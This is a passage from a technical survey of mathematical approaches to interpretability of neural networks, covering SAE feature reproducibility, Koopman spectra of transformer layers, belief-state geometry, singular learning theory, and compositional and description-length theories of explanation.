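Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, though features could still score highly on interpretability. This is evidence that stable features in the trained model reflect something it learned, but not that each one is a separate part of its computation.

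### The assumption that seems to fail

The recovery theorems assume that features are distinguishable when they are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues require small overlaps between directions, Zhou and Klindt require that no small group of features cancels out, and Nelson and colleagues require observed combinations to be nearly orthogonal. A group of features that shares a low-dimensional subspace violates all three conditions. For instance, any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

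Real models appear to contain such groups. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable features rarely reappear, the subspaces they span are similar from one seed to the next. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE, and it worked about as well on another. They also reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently found the other 80, but a learned direction in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. An SAE's features for the days of the week could be unstable for the same reason, since language models arrange the days in a circle and an SAE can cover a circle with many different sets of directions.

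The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the simulation. Its unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions and its stable ones over 80%, and subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Near-orthogonality may not be the only assumption that fails, because the unexplained part of Pythia's activations suggests that those activations are not exactly sparse sums.

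Where the explanation does hold, we can identify the subspace but not the individual directions within it. The subspace may be enough for steering a concept, but editing a single feature would rely on a direction that training with another random seed would probably not have produced.

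## Networks studied as dynamical systems

Some researchers look for structure in how a network's state changes from layer to layer or from token to token, or in how its components respond when the data shift. They use mathematics from statistical physics and from dynamical systems theory, which studies rules that turn each state into the next. SAE training, by contrast, uses one layer's activations and ignores what the next layer does with them.

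### Depth as time

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, follow a single token position through a transformer. Its residual-stream vector $x_\ell$ is the state at time $\ell$. The attention output $u_\ell$, which brings in information from other positions, is an external input:

$$s_\ell = x_\ell + u_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = s_\ell + m(s_\ell),$$

where $m$ is the layer's MLP together with its normalisation step. Let $F$ stand for the whole step from one state to the next.

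This rule is nonlinear, but the Koopman operator describes it linearly by acting on functions of the state, called observables, instead of the state itself. The operator replaces each observable $\psi(x)$ with its value one step later, $\psi(F(x))$, and this replacement is linear in $\psi$ for any $F$.

Take a state with two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and a rule that turns $p$ into $0.5p$ and $q$ into $0.8q + p^2$. The square makes the rule nonlinear. If we track the three observables $p$, $q$ and $p^2$, one step changes them as follows:

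$$p \to 0.5\,p, \qquad q \to 0.8\,q + p^2, \qquad p^2 \to 0.25\,p^2.$$

Each new value is a linear combination of the three old ones, so a 3×3 matrix $A$ describes the rule exactly. Its eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and together they form its spectrum. $A$ scales each of its eigenvectors, which Dhor and Chen call Koopman modes, by the corresponding eigenvalue. Tracking $p+q$ instead of $q$ would change the matrix but not the spectrum.

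The calculation works only because the list of observables, called the dictionary, satisfies the invariance condition. This means that the dictionary is closed, so each observable's value after one step is a linear combination of the current values of the observables on the list. The dictionary $\{p, q\}$ violates this condition because $0.8q + p^2$ is not a linear combination of $p$ and $q$. Some rules make closure hard to achieve with simple functions. If the rule squares $p$, tracking $p$ requires $p^2$, which requires $p^4$, and so on. For a transformer, the condition must hold for every attention input, and $A$ is then an average over those inputs.

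The spectrum depends on the dictionary as well as the model, although Dhor and Chen call it an intrinsic property of the model. In the example, the dictionaries $\{p\}$ and $\{p, p^2, p^3\}$ are both closed, but the first has the single eigenvalue 0.5, while the second has the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. All three are eigenvalues of the same rule, and the choice of dictionary determines which of them a researcher finds.

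### The recovery theorem

Suppose that a dictionary of $N$ observables is closed. A researcher records $M$ samples, each with a state, an attention input and the next state, and fits $A$ by least squares. Dhor and Chen prove that, for large enough $M$, one can pair the estimated eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_k$ with the true ones so that

$$\max_k |\hat\lambda_k - \lambda_{\pi(k)}| \le C\sqrt{\frac{N + \log(1/\delta)}{M}}$$

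with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\pi$ is the pairing. The constant $C$ grows as the eigenvectors of $A$ get further from orthogonal and as the observables get closer to redundant. Four times as many samples roughly halve the error, and Dhor and Chen also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate.

The proof has three steps. First, the averages used in the fit converge to their true values at rate $M^{-1/2}$. Second, the fitted matrix converges at the same rate as long as the observables are not nearly redundant. Third, a small error in a matrix changes its eigenvalues by at most a bounded multiple of that error.

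The theorem also assumes that the attention input is uncorrelated with the state, although the network computes both from the same residual stream. In the three models Dhor and Chen tested, the strongest correlation between a direction of the input and a direction of the lifted state was between 0.82 and 0.96, but the state explained only 8% to 22% of the input's overall variance. Subtracting the explained part before fitting moved the eigenvalues by five to nine times the sampling error, so fitting with and without the subtraction estimates different things. Dhor and Chen regard this as the sharpest open question in their framework.

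### Results on three language models

The true spectrum of a pretrained model is unknown, so Dhor and Chen split their samples into two halves from different documents, fitted a matrix to each, and measured the largest gap between paired eigenvalues. Their dictionary of 32 observables combined leading principal components with random nonlinear functions.

| Model | Exponent of $M$ in the split-half gap (theory: −0.5) | Relative closure error | Gap between adjacent layers, in multiples of the split-half gap |
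|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | 0.18 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | 0.15 | 6.1 |

The gap shrank with more data on all three models, but only Qwen matched the predicted rate. Even on Qwen, the median gap shrank more slowly, with an exponent of −0.338. On GPT-2 small, four times as many samples reduced the gap by about a third instead of the predicted half. The theorem's guarantee for this dictionary starts at roughly 10 million samples on GPT-2 small, but the experiment used 400,000. Recovering the modes as well as the eigenvalues would take about $6 \times 10^{16}$ samples.

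A split-half test can also miss the bias caused by a dictionary that isn't closed, because both halves use the same dictionary and the bias is much the same in each. This bias does not shrink with more data, according to Dhor and Chen's own analysis, and the closure errors in the table show that it could be substantial.

This seems to explain why their test for comparing models failed. The test counts two models as distinct if their spectra differ by more than the split-half gap. It separated all 36 pairs from different model families, but also all nine pairs of Pythia-160M models that differed only in random seed. Even the closest of these nine pairs differed by 4.6 times the split-half gap. Each model had its own fitted dictionary, so the comparison included differences between dictionaries. Pairs that differed only in seed tended to be closer than pairs from different families, which suggests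 using the seed pairs to set the threshold.

### Different weights in every layer

In an ordinary dynamical system, the same rule applies at every step. A transformer's layers have different weights, so Dhor and Chen fit a separate matrix to each. Adjacent layers differ by much more than sampling error (last column of the table), which supports this choice. Using separate matrices instead of a single one also reduced the error in predicting the next state by 39% on GPT-2 small, 22% on Gemma and 16% on Qwen.

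The theorem concerns one layer at a time, so it survives this change, but the usual interpretation of eigenvalues does not. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that a mode halves at every step if the same matrix acts repeatedly. A transformer applies each layer's matrix once, and the eigenvalues of separate matrices do not determine those of their product. For example, both factors in

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

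have only zero eigenvalues, but their product has the eigenvalue 4.

The claim that the framework can absorb other methods depends partly on whether the layers share one matrix $A$. Dhor and Chen show that activation patching, path patching and ablation all add some vector $\delta$ to the observables at one layer. After $k$ layers, the effect is $A^k\delta$, and each mode of $A$ contributes to it separately. If the matrix differs between layers, a product of the different matrices replaces $A^k$, and the modes generally mix. Dhor and Chen have not yet compared the formula with measured patching effects.

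### The identifiable and the legible

To test whether the modes are meaningful, Dhor and Chen removed some of them from layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing the eight most relevant modes reduced the logit difference by 25%, while removing eight principal components of the activations reduced it by 60%. Removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%. Removing 32 modes reduced it by 41%, and removing 32 principal components reduced it by 67%.

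The modes also did not match the known circuit. The alignment between 96 of the 128 modes and the directions that the name movers write to was only 0.26, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace. The choice of relevant modes was unstable. When Dhor and Chen selected the top 16 from independent samples, the agreement between the subspaces was only 0.29, where 1 means identical.

They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". Part of their argument is a theorem. Principal components are always orthogonal, while a matrix's eigenvectors can be chosen orthogonal only if the matrix is of a type called normal. The fitted matrices were far from normal, so the modes cannot coincide with the principal components. But this does not prove that the modes are illegible, and principal components aren't especially easy to interpret either. The evidence that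 the modes are hard to read comes from the IOI experiment, which covers one task in one model.

An experiment with SAEs supports the conclusion more directly. Dhor and Chen trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an added penalty for violating closure. The penalty made the spectra more reproducible, reducing the split-half gap between them by 41%. But the features, which are what people try to read, became less similar across seeds, with average similarity falling from 0.53 to 0.43.

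Dhor and Chen also argue that SAE features vary between seeds because the SAE objective does not require closure. Their theorem does not imply this, because it shows only that closure is sufficient for recovery. Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for SAEs does not use closure. The closure measurements also depended on how Dhor and Chen picked 32 features from each SAE. The most frequently active features were further from closure than Dhor and Chen's own dictionary, but the features with the highest variance were closer to it.

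### Beliefs about a hidden process

Each token in a text can also be treated as one time step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must keep track of to predict data from a hidden Markov model. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token with each change. An ideal predictor cannot see the state, so it keeps a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, called its belief state.

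Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the belief $\eta$ (a row vector) becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, named after what comes next: $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$. The predictor initially gives each state a probability of 1/3, and the first symbol it receives is a 1.

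- State $S_0$ never emits a 1, so it drops out.
- State $S_1$ always emits a 1 and moves to $S_R$, which contributes 1/3 to $S_R$.
- State $S_R$ emits a 1 half the time and moves to $S_0$, which contributes 1/6 to $S_0$.

Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a new belief of 1/3 for $S_0$, 0 for $S_1$ and 2/3 for $S_R$. If the next token is another 1, only $S_R$ could have produced it, and the predictor becomes certain that the process is in $S_0$. If the next token is a 0, the belief becomes 1/2 for $S_0$ and 1/2 for $S_1$. The predictor then expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, as it did at the start, but its predictions for later tokens are different.

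A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to predict the beliefs from its 64-dimensional final activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of the data held out from one of the regressions. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs.

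A second process emits two random bits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and only loosely followed differences in next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This information was spread over several layers, so Shai and colleagues could see it only by combining the layers.

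The theory proves that an ideal predictor needs different internal states for two histories if and only if they imply different probabilities for the future. It does not prove that a transformer stores beliefs linearly, or even that it stores the whole belief at each position, since a transformer can attend to earlier tokens. The XOR result is therefore informative, but it is a probe result and does not show that the network uses the beliefs.

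### Later work on belief states

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention as moving information within the space of beliefs until the full geometry has formed. It also reports that recurrent networks have the same geometry, which suggests that the task determines the geometry more than the architecture does.

A practical objection is that a realistic process has far too many hidden states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies processes with several parts. If two parts have three states each, a joint belief has nine probabilities, eight of them free because they sum to 1. If the parts are independent once the tokens are known, the joint belief is a product of two separate beliefs, which together have only four free numbers. The paper proves that such a belief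 remains a product after every update, and that storing the factors in orthogonal subspaces loses no information.

The test used five parts whose separate outputs were combined into a single token. A joint belief about all five parts varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored belief, which tracks each part separately, varies in $5 \times 2 = 10$. In the trained transformer, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. When the parts were not fully independent, factoring made predictions worse, but the networks still learned a factored representation first and added dimensions later. This may explain why networks store different properties in separate linear subspaces, as much of interpretability research assumes they do.

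*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows the limits of the theory on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. The best layer predicted an ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and the current state with 57.7% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model that had seen the same states equally often could also predict the current state fairly well, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief tracking.

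*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how a model will treat sequences it never saw in training. The theory specifies which histories a predictor must distinguish, but not which ones the network will represent as similar. The paper looks to the architecture to explain those similarities.

Much probing work could be brought into this framework. Researchers usually choose a property to probe for without knowing whether it matters, whereas this theory predicts what a probe should find. But the prediction requires knowing the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for natural language.

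### Susceptibilities

A third approach perturbs the data and the weights instead of following a computation. It uses singular learning theory, which studies the loss around a network's trained weights. The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The volume of weight settings with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

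With two weights $u$ and $v$ and a loss of $u^2 + v^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, only the sum matters, so the weights can move in one direction without changing the loss. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The coefficient $\lambda$ thus measures how tightly the data constrain the weights.

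Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a component reacts to a shift in the data, such as a little more computer code. They consider many small random changes to the component's weights, with changes that raise the loss less being more likely. Let $\phi_C$ be the resulting rise in the overall loss, and let $\Delta L$ be the loss on the new kind of data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as the data shift, in suitable units, and they prove that it equals a covariance:

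$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L).$$

This avoids retraining the model on the shifted data. One can also calculate $\chi$ for a single token by using the loss on that token as the "new data".

For example, suppose three equally likely changes to an attention head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on a certain token by 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The token's loss minus the overall loss is then 0, 0.3 and 0.6, up to a constant that does not affect the covariance. The covariance of this difference with the overall loss is $0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.02$, so $\chi = -0.02$. Damaging this head hurts the prediction of that token more than predictions in general. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues interpret low values as the head promoting the token and high values as suppressing it.

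They applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with one row per token and one column per head, and computed its principal components. The first was nearly the same for all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence as it went before, from all other heads. This happened in all four models they trained with different seeds.

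The method found this grouping without anyone specifying a circuit, although earlier work had already identified the heads. The second component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who did not know the circuit might not have looked there. Susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the effect of ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means they are not a substitute for causal tests.

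Data attribution fits into this framework exactly. If the shift adds weight to one training example and the observable is the loss on one test example, the covariance is a Bayesian form of the influence function, a standard score for how much a training example matters. Baker and colleagues prove no comparable result for circuits. The main practical weakness is the sampling of weight changes, because its accuracy depends on settings that researchers do not yet understand well.

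### A test with a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined the same theory in Pythia-1B. They measured learning coefficients and related quantities, rather than susceptibilities, to investigate whether the components that matter in causal tests are also the ones whose weights the data constrain most.

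Ji and colleagues first used interventions to find a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs that predicts closing brackets. They then measured all 144 components of the model at 154 points during training. The usual sampling method was unsuitable for a model of this size because it moved weights by several times their typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions. With a stronger pull towards the trained weights, the samples no longer reflected the loss at all. Ji and colleagues therefore allowed only changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Baker and colleagues use the same kind of sampler, so this problem could also affect susceptibilities in large models.

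Ji and colleagues prove that, under a regularity condition, a component's learning coefficient is half the number of independent constraints that the predictions place on its weights. The coefficient therefore doesn't measure the size of the component's effect. For example, if a component contributes $s\theta$ to the output and the trained value of $\theta$ is 1, the loss is $s^2(\theta-1)^2/2$. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every $s$, but removing the component raises the loss by $s^2/2$, which can be very small or very large.

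At the end of training, the rank correlation between the learning coefficient and the effect of ablation was 0.64. It was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for such text. They also tracked the Fisher trace, which measures how much small changes in a component's weights affect the predictions on average. Changes in this trace between successive checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the ablation effect.

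Most of that agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. Replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median over all components still gave a correlation of 0.50. The sensitivity of the predictions to scaling a component's output correlated almost perfectly with the ablation effect (0.97). This is less surprising than it looks, because scaling an output slightly is already an intervention.

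Groups of components caused the same difficulty as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. For the eight heads in the first layer, the sum of the Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Singular learning theory can therefore describe small interventions on single components, but large or joint interventions need terms beyond the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues measured some of these terms for pairs of components and found that they correlated weakly with the interaction effects (about 0.15).

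### A proposal for scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme based on renormalisation, which physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. They average out the finest details, rescale what remains so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements, and repeat. Quantities that grow under this procedure are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant.

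For example, suppose many neighbouring measurements share an offset of 0.5 and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over blocks of 100 leaves the offset at 0.5 but reduces the noise to 0.1, so the offset remains in the coarse description, while the noise soon becomes small enough to ignore. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues want to bound how much the details omitted from an explanation could affect the behaviour it describes.

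Such a limit is the programme's goal, and its proponents do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense. A physical system has an obvious scale, such as distance, but a language model has several candidates, including context length and the strength of correlations between activations. Different choices could lead to different coarse descriptions. If the programme succeeded, it could cover principal component analysis, pruning, clustering and SAEs, all of which discard detail according to some cut-off.

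Greenspan and colleagues illustrate scale with SAEs, where a larger dictionary may split a "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs learn less similar features across random seeds, so dictionary size is at best a rough measure of scale. Greenspan and colleagues also expect the right scale to be more complicated than a single setting.

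## Composition and description length as a general theory

Greenspan and colleagues hope to bound how much an explanation loses by leaving out detail. Gauderis and colleagues build a general theory, compositional interpretability, around a similar trade-off. Its two principles are that explanations of a model's parts must combine into an explanation of the whole, and that the shortest sufficiently accurate explanation is best. They state the theory in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, but diagrams of boxes and wires are enough to explain the main ideas.

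### Parts that add up

A model's syntax is a wiring diagram $D$, and its semantics is a function for each box in the diagram. In a transformer, the boxes might be attention heads and MLPs. Let $F(D)$ be the function that the boxes compute together.

There are two ways to explain such a model. One is to label each box and combine the labels along the wires, which gives an explanation $I_S(D)$. The other is to work out what the model computes and describe that, which gives $I_C(F(D))$. Gauderis and colleagues require the two to agree, both for single boxes and for the whole:

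$$I_S(D) = I_C(F(D)).$$

In category theory, this means the diagram of these maps commutes. Suppose one box doubles a number and the next adds 3. If a researcher labels the first box "doubles" and the second "adds 5", the labels combine to $2x+5$, but the model computes $2x+3$, so at least one label is wrong.

The condition allows empty labels, such as calling every box "a mathematical function". Taken strictly, it also cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, because the right-hand side depends only on that function. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a stronger requirement, compositional faithfulness, under which each box's label must be enough to reconstruct the box's function to within a tolerance $\epsilon$.

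They argue that reconstructing every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is exactly true only when the error per part, $\epsilon$, is zero, since small errors can grow as they pass through later parts. In a chain of ten boxes, each of which can double a difference in its input, an error of $\epsilon$ per box can add up to $(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^9)\,\epsilon = 1{,}023\,\epsilon$.

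### Why the two costs are kept apart

Statisticians add the two terms of a description length, one for the explanation and one for its corrections, to guard against fitting noise. A trained network's outputs contain no such noise, because anyone with the parameters can compute them exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore treat the two terms separately. The user sets a limit on error, and the task is to find the shortest explanation within that limit.

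Nobody has an agreed code for explanations in human terms, so they bound the length from above by

$$\underbrace{L(D) + \sum_{f} L(F(f))}_{L_{\text{rep}}} \; + \; L_{\text{int}}.$$

The representation cost $L_{\text{rep}}$ covers the wiring and the function in each box $f$. The interpretation cost $L_{\text{int}}$ covers the method for translating those functions into human concepts. The bound holds because anyone with the model and the translation method can derive the explanation.

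Most of the theory concerns compressive refinement, which means rearranging a model to reduce $L_{\text{rep}}$ while keeping its overall function the same within the tolerance. The example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Every box is a linear map. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Arrangement | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
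|---|---|---|---|
| One block from all inputs to all scores | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

In the middle arrangement, one box condenses 32 of the inputs into four numbers. The animal part takes only these four numbers as input, and the colour part uses them along with the other 32 inputs. The last arrangement removes the connection from the shared box to the colour part. This preserves the function only if the eight weights on that connection had no effect on the output.

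Cutting the connection saves bits however many bits are assigned to each parameter, box or wire, because it removes parameters as well as a wire. Splitting up the single block saves bits only if boxes and wires take few enough bits. If each box or wire took 100 bits, the single block would have the shortest description of the three, at 2,348 bits compared with 2,500 for the separate pathways.

The separate pathways do not give the shortest description, even under the original coding scheme. Multiplying the two matrices on the animal pathway into one reduces the total to 1,136 bits. It also removes the four intermediate numbers, which would be a loss if they were meaningful. Gauderis and colleagues call such merging abstraction and allow researchers to combine it with refinement.

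### The parsimony criterion

Suppose a refinement turns model $M$ into $M'$. The parsimony criterion states that the total cost does not rise if and only if

$$L_{\text{rep}}(M) - L_{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L_{\text{int}}(M') - L_{\text{int}}(M).$$

The representation's description must shrink by at least as much as the interpretation's description grows. The result assumes only that the same translation method applies to both models, and it follows directly from the definition of total description length. But it compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the shortest possible explanation gets shorter.

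It is difficult to apply because $L_{\text{int}}$ depends on the person. In principle, this term would penalise the elaborate alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues used to fit almost any algorithm to a network, but the size of the penalty is undefined until someone chooses a code.

Gauderis and colleagues avoid measuring $L_{\text{int}}$ by choosing a code for models in which a shorter representation never has a higher $L_{\text{int}}$. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion, but only because the choice of code assumes that shorter representations are no harder to understand. They expect this because they conjecture that humans can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour, since models and people exploit similar regularities. The theorems do not depend on this conjecture, but the practical value of compression does.

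Dividing boxes further could also make the connections between them unmanageable. A theorem offered in response shows that deep networks of moderate size can approximate any function that splits into polynomially many pieces with a few inputs each, which includes everything a computer can calculate efficiently. But a polynomial number of pieces may still be far too many for a person to understand, and the theorem does not show how to find them in a trained network.

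### Where existing methods fit

Gauderis and colleagues classify methods by how closely a new decomposition must follow the original model.

| Method | What the decomposition must match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (attribution scores drawn over an image) | There is no decomposition | Different mechanisms with the same outputs |
| Analysis of attention heads | The architecture, which stays as it is | Units that span several heads or occupy part of one |
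| Transcoders (sparse replacements for single MLPs) | Each original component | Patterns that span several components |
| Attribution graphs (maps of influence between learned features) | Only the whole model's behaviour | Which original component does what |
| Weight-sparse transformers (trained with most weights at zero) | Nothing, since the model is new | How an existing model works |

The table groups sparse autoencoders with transcoders. It helps predict blind spots, but it does not derive any method's results or show which method is most faithful. Compressive refinement is meant to find candidate algorithms, while causal abstraction tests an algorithm that somebody has already proposed.

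### Measuring the costs in trained networks

Gauderis and colleagues analyse only one model, the classifier, which they constructed for illustration. Other researchers have worked on measuring the two costs in trained networks.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) addresses faithfulness by comparing networks directly from their weights. The networks it studies multiply the outputs of two linear maps instead of applying an activation function, so each network output is a polynomial in the inputs. The similarity score is 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's, regardless of how the weights are arranged.

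They tested the score on a network that reads house numbers, after training it to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Using the score, they detected the change and traced it to the digit 9, while comparing outputs on ordinary images missed it. The largest model they tested was a two-layer language model. The method doesn't work on standard transformers, and the score is an average over random Gaussian inputs, so even a score just below 1 doesn't bound the error on any particular input.

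In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) seek short descriptions of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any given input and the others can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage.

The pieces were mostly easy to interpret, and the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one piece by hand. But the decomposition was only partly faithful. The researchers searched for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant pieces and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

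Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is necessary, because a much shorter description may justify failures in extremely rare cases. They also caution that a short description of the parameters is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

### Short and understandable

Standard description length ignores the effort of decoding, as mutual information does in probing. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the text it encodes, but people can't read it without decompressing it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that description length assumes unlimited computing capacity and so models people poorly. They point to measures for observers with limited capacity as a possible replacement.

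According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), brevity is one of the most common stand-ins for interpretability, but only studies with people can measure interpretability itself. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the largest group of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. These results support explanations with few concepts, but they do not show that fewer bits are better, since a single concept can take many bits to define.

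### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the philosophy of science instead of from composition. (Ayonrinde is also a co-author of the compositional theory.) They take as basic a set of explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give formulas for many of them. Co-explanation, for example, measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together than separately:

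$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose $E$ implies that two neurons always switch on together, half the time. Then $E$ gives a probability of 1/2 to both being on, while treating the neurons separately gives 1/4, so the co-explanation is 1 bit.

Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. In their formula, a hard-to-vary explanation $E$ is a local maximum of $\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. If both terms are in bits, this quantity is the negative of the two-part description length, so no small edit to the explanation can shorten the total description.

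Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some measure of simplicity is necessary, because a complete record of a network's calculations, like a circuit that contains the whole network, is accurate but gives little insight. They do not settle on one measure. Simplicity could be measured by the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can rank explanations differently.

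Two researchers used a rubric of explanatory virtues to rate clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Circuit analysis rated poorly on unifying different phenomena and on appealing to general laws. The researchers considered compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. These ratings are judgments, and the researchers did not test whether explanations with more virtues are true more often.

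### Symmetries and the Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, begin with the user. A symmetry is a property that stays the same under some transformation, and they propose four for an interpretable model:

- The user can predict its outputs using their own mental model.
- It keeps only the input information that the task requires.
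- Its concepts mean the same to the model as to the user.
- It belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

Checking the first condition case by case is infeasible, since even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible values. The other conditions are meant to make the check manageable. In one example, a model computes a probabilistic version of XOR. A student who can reason only about linear formulas cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who also understands formulas with a bend can, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

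The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments. Gauderis and colleagues object that such strict conditions are hard to apply to existing networks, and they prefer to place every model on a scale.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, turns this approach into a procedure. One states what a particular user needs, expresses these needs as symmetries, and builds the symmetries into the training objective or the architecture. A user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time needs the model's concepts to agree with their own, and its output to depend only on those concepts, through a manageable formula.

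The second requirement can be tested locally by checking that the output does not change in any direction that keeps all the concepts constant. With one concept and one output, the violation is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. If the concept is $z_1$ and the output is $z_1 + 0.5z_2$, the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$, and the violation is 0.2.

Barbiero and colleagues applied the recipe to several trained models:

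- Three vision-language models had to judge which of two images was redder. They often disagreed with each other and with the correct order, and for two of them the answer could depend on which image came first. For one of these, comparing its internal image representations with a few ordered examples gave a perfect ranking.
- For Qwen2.5, a language model, they compared the gradients of its predictions with those of its written reasoning. The violation was above 0.8. This suggests that the two rely on different information, but it does not test whether changing the reasoning would change the answer.
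- Steerling-8B is a language model built around labelled concepts. About 500 of its roughly 33,000 labelled concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1, after they had excluded another 101,000 unlabelled ones from the calculation. Forcing the model to use only 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

They also trained small language models on children's stories, with 623 concepts. A model that predicted words from concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second path that can carry any other information, closed most of the gap. In their own design, training the residual cannot affect the concept path, so switching the residual off leaves a fully interpretable model.

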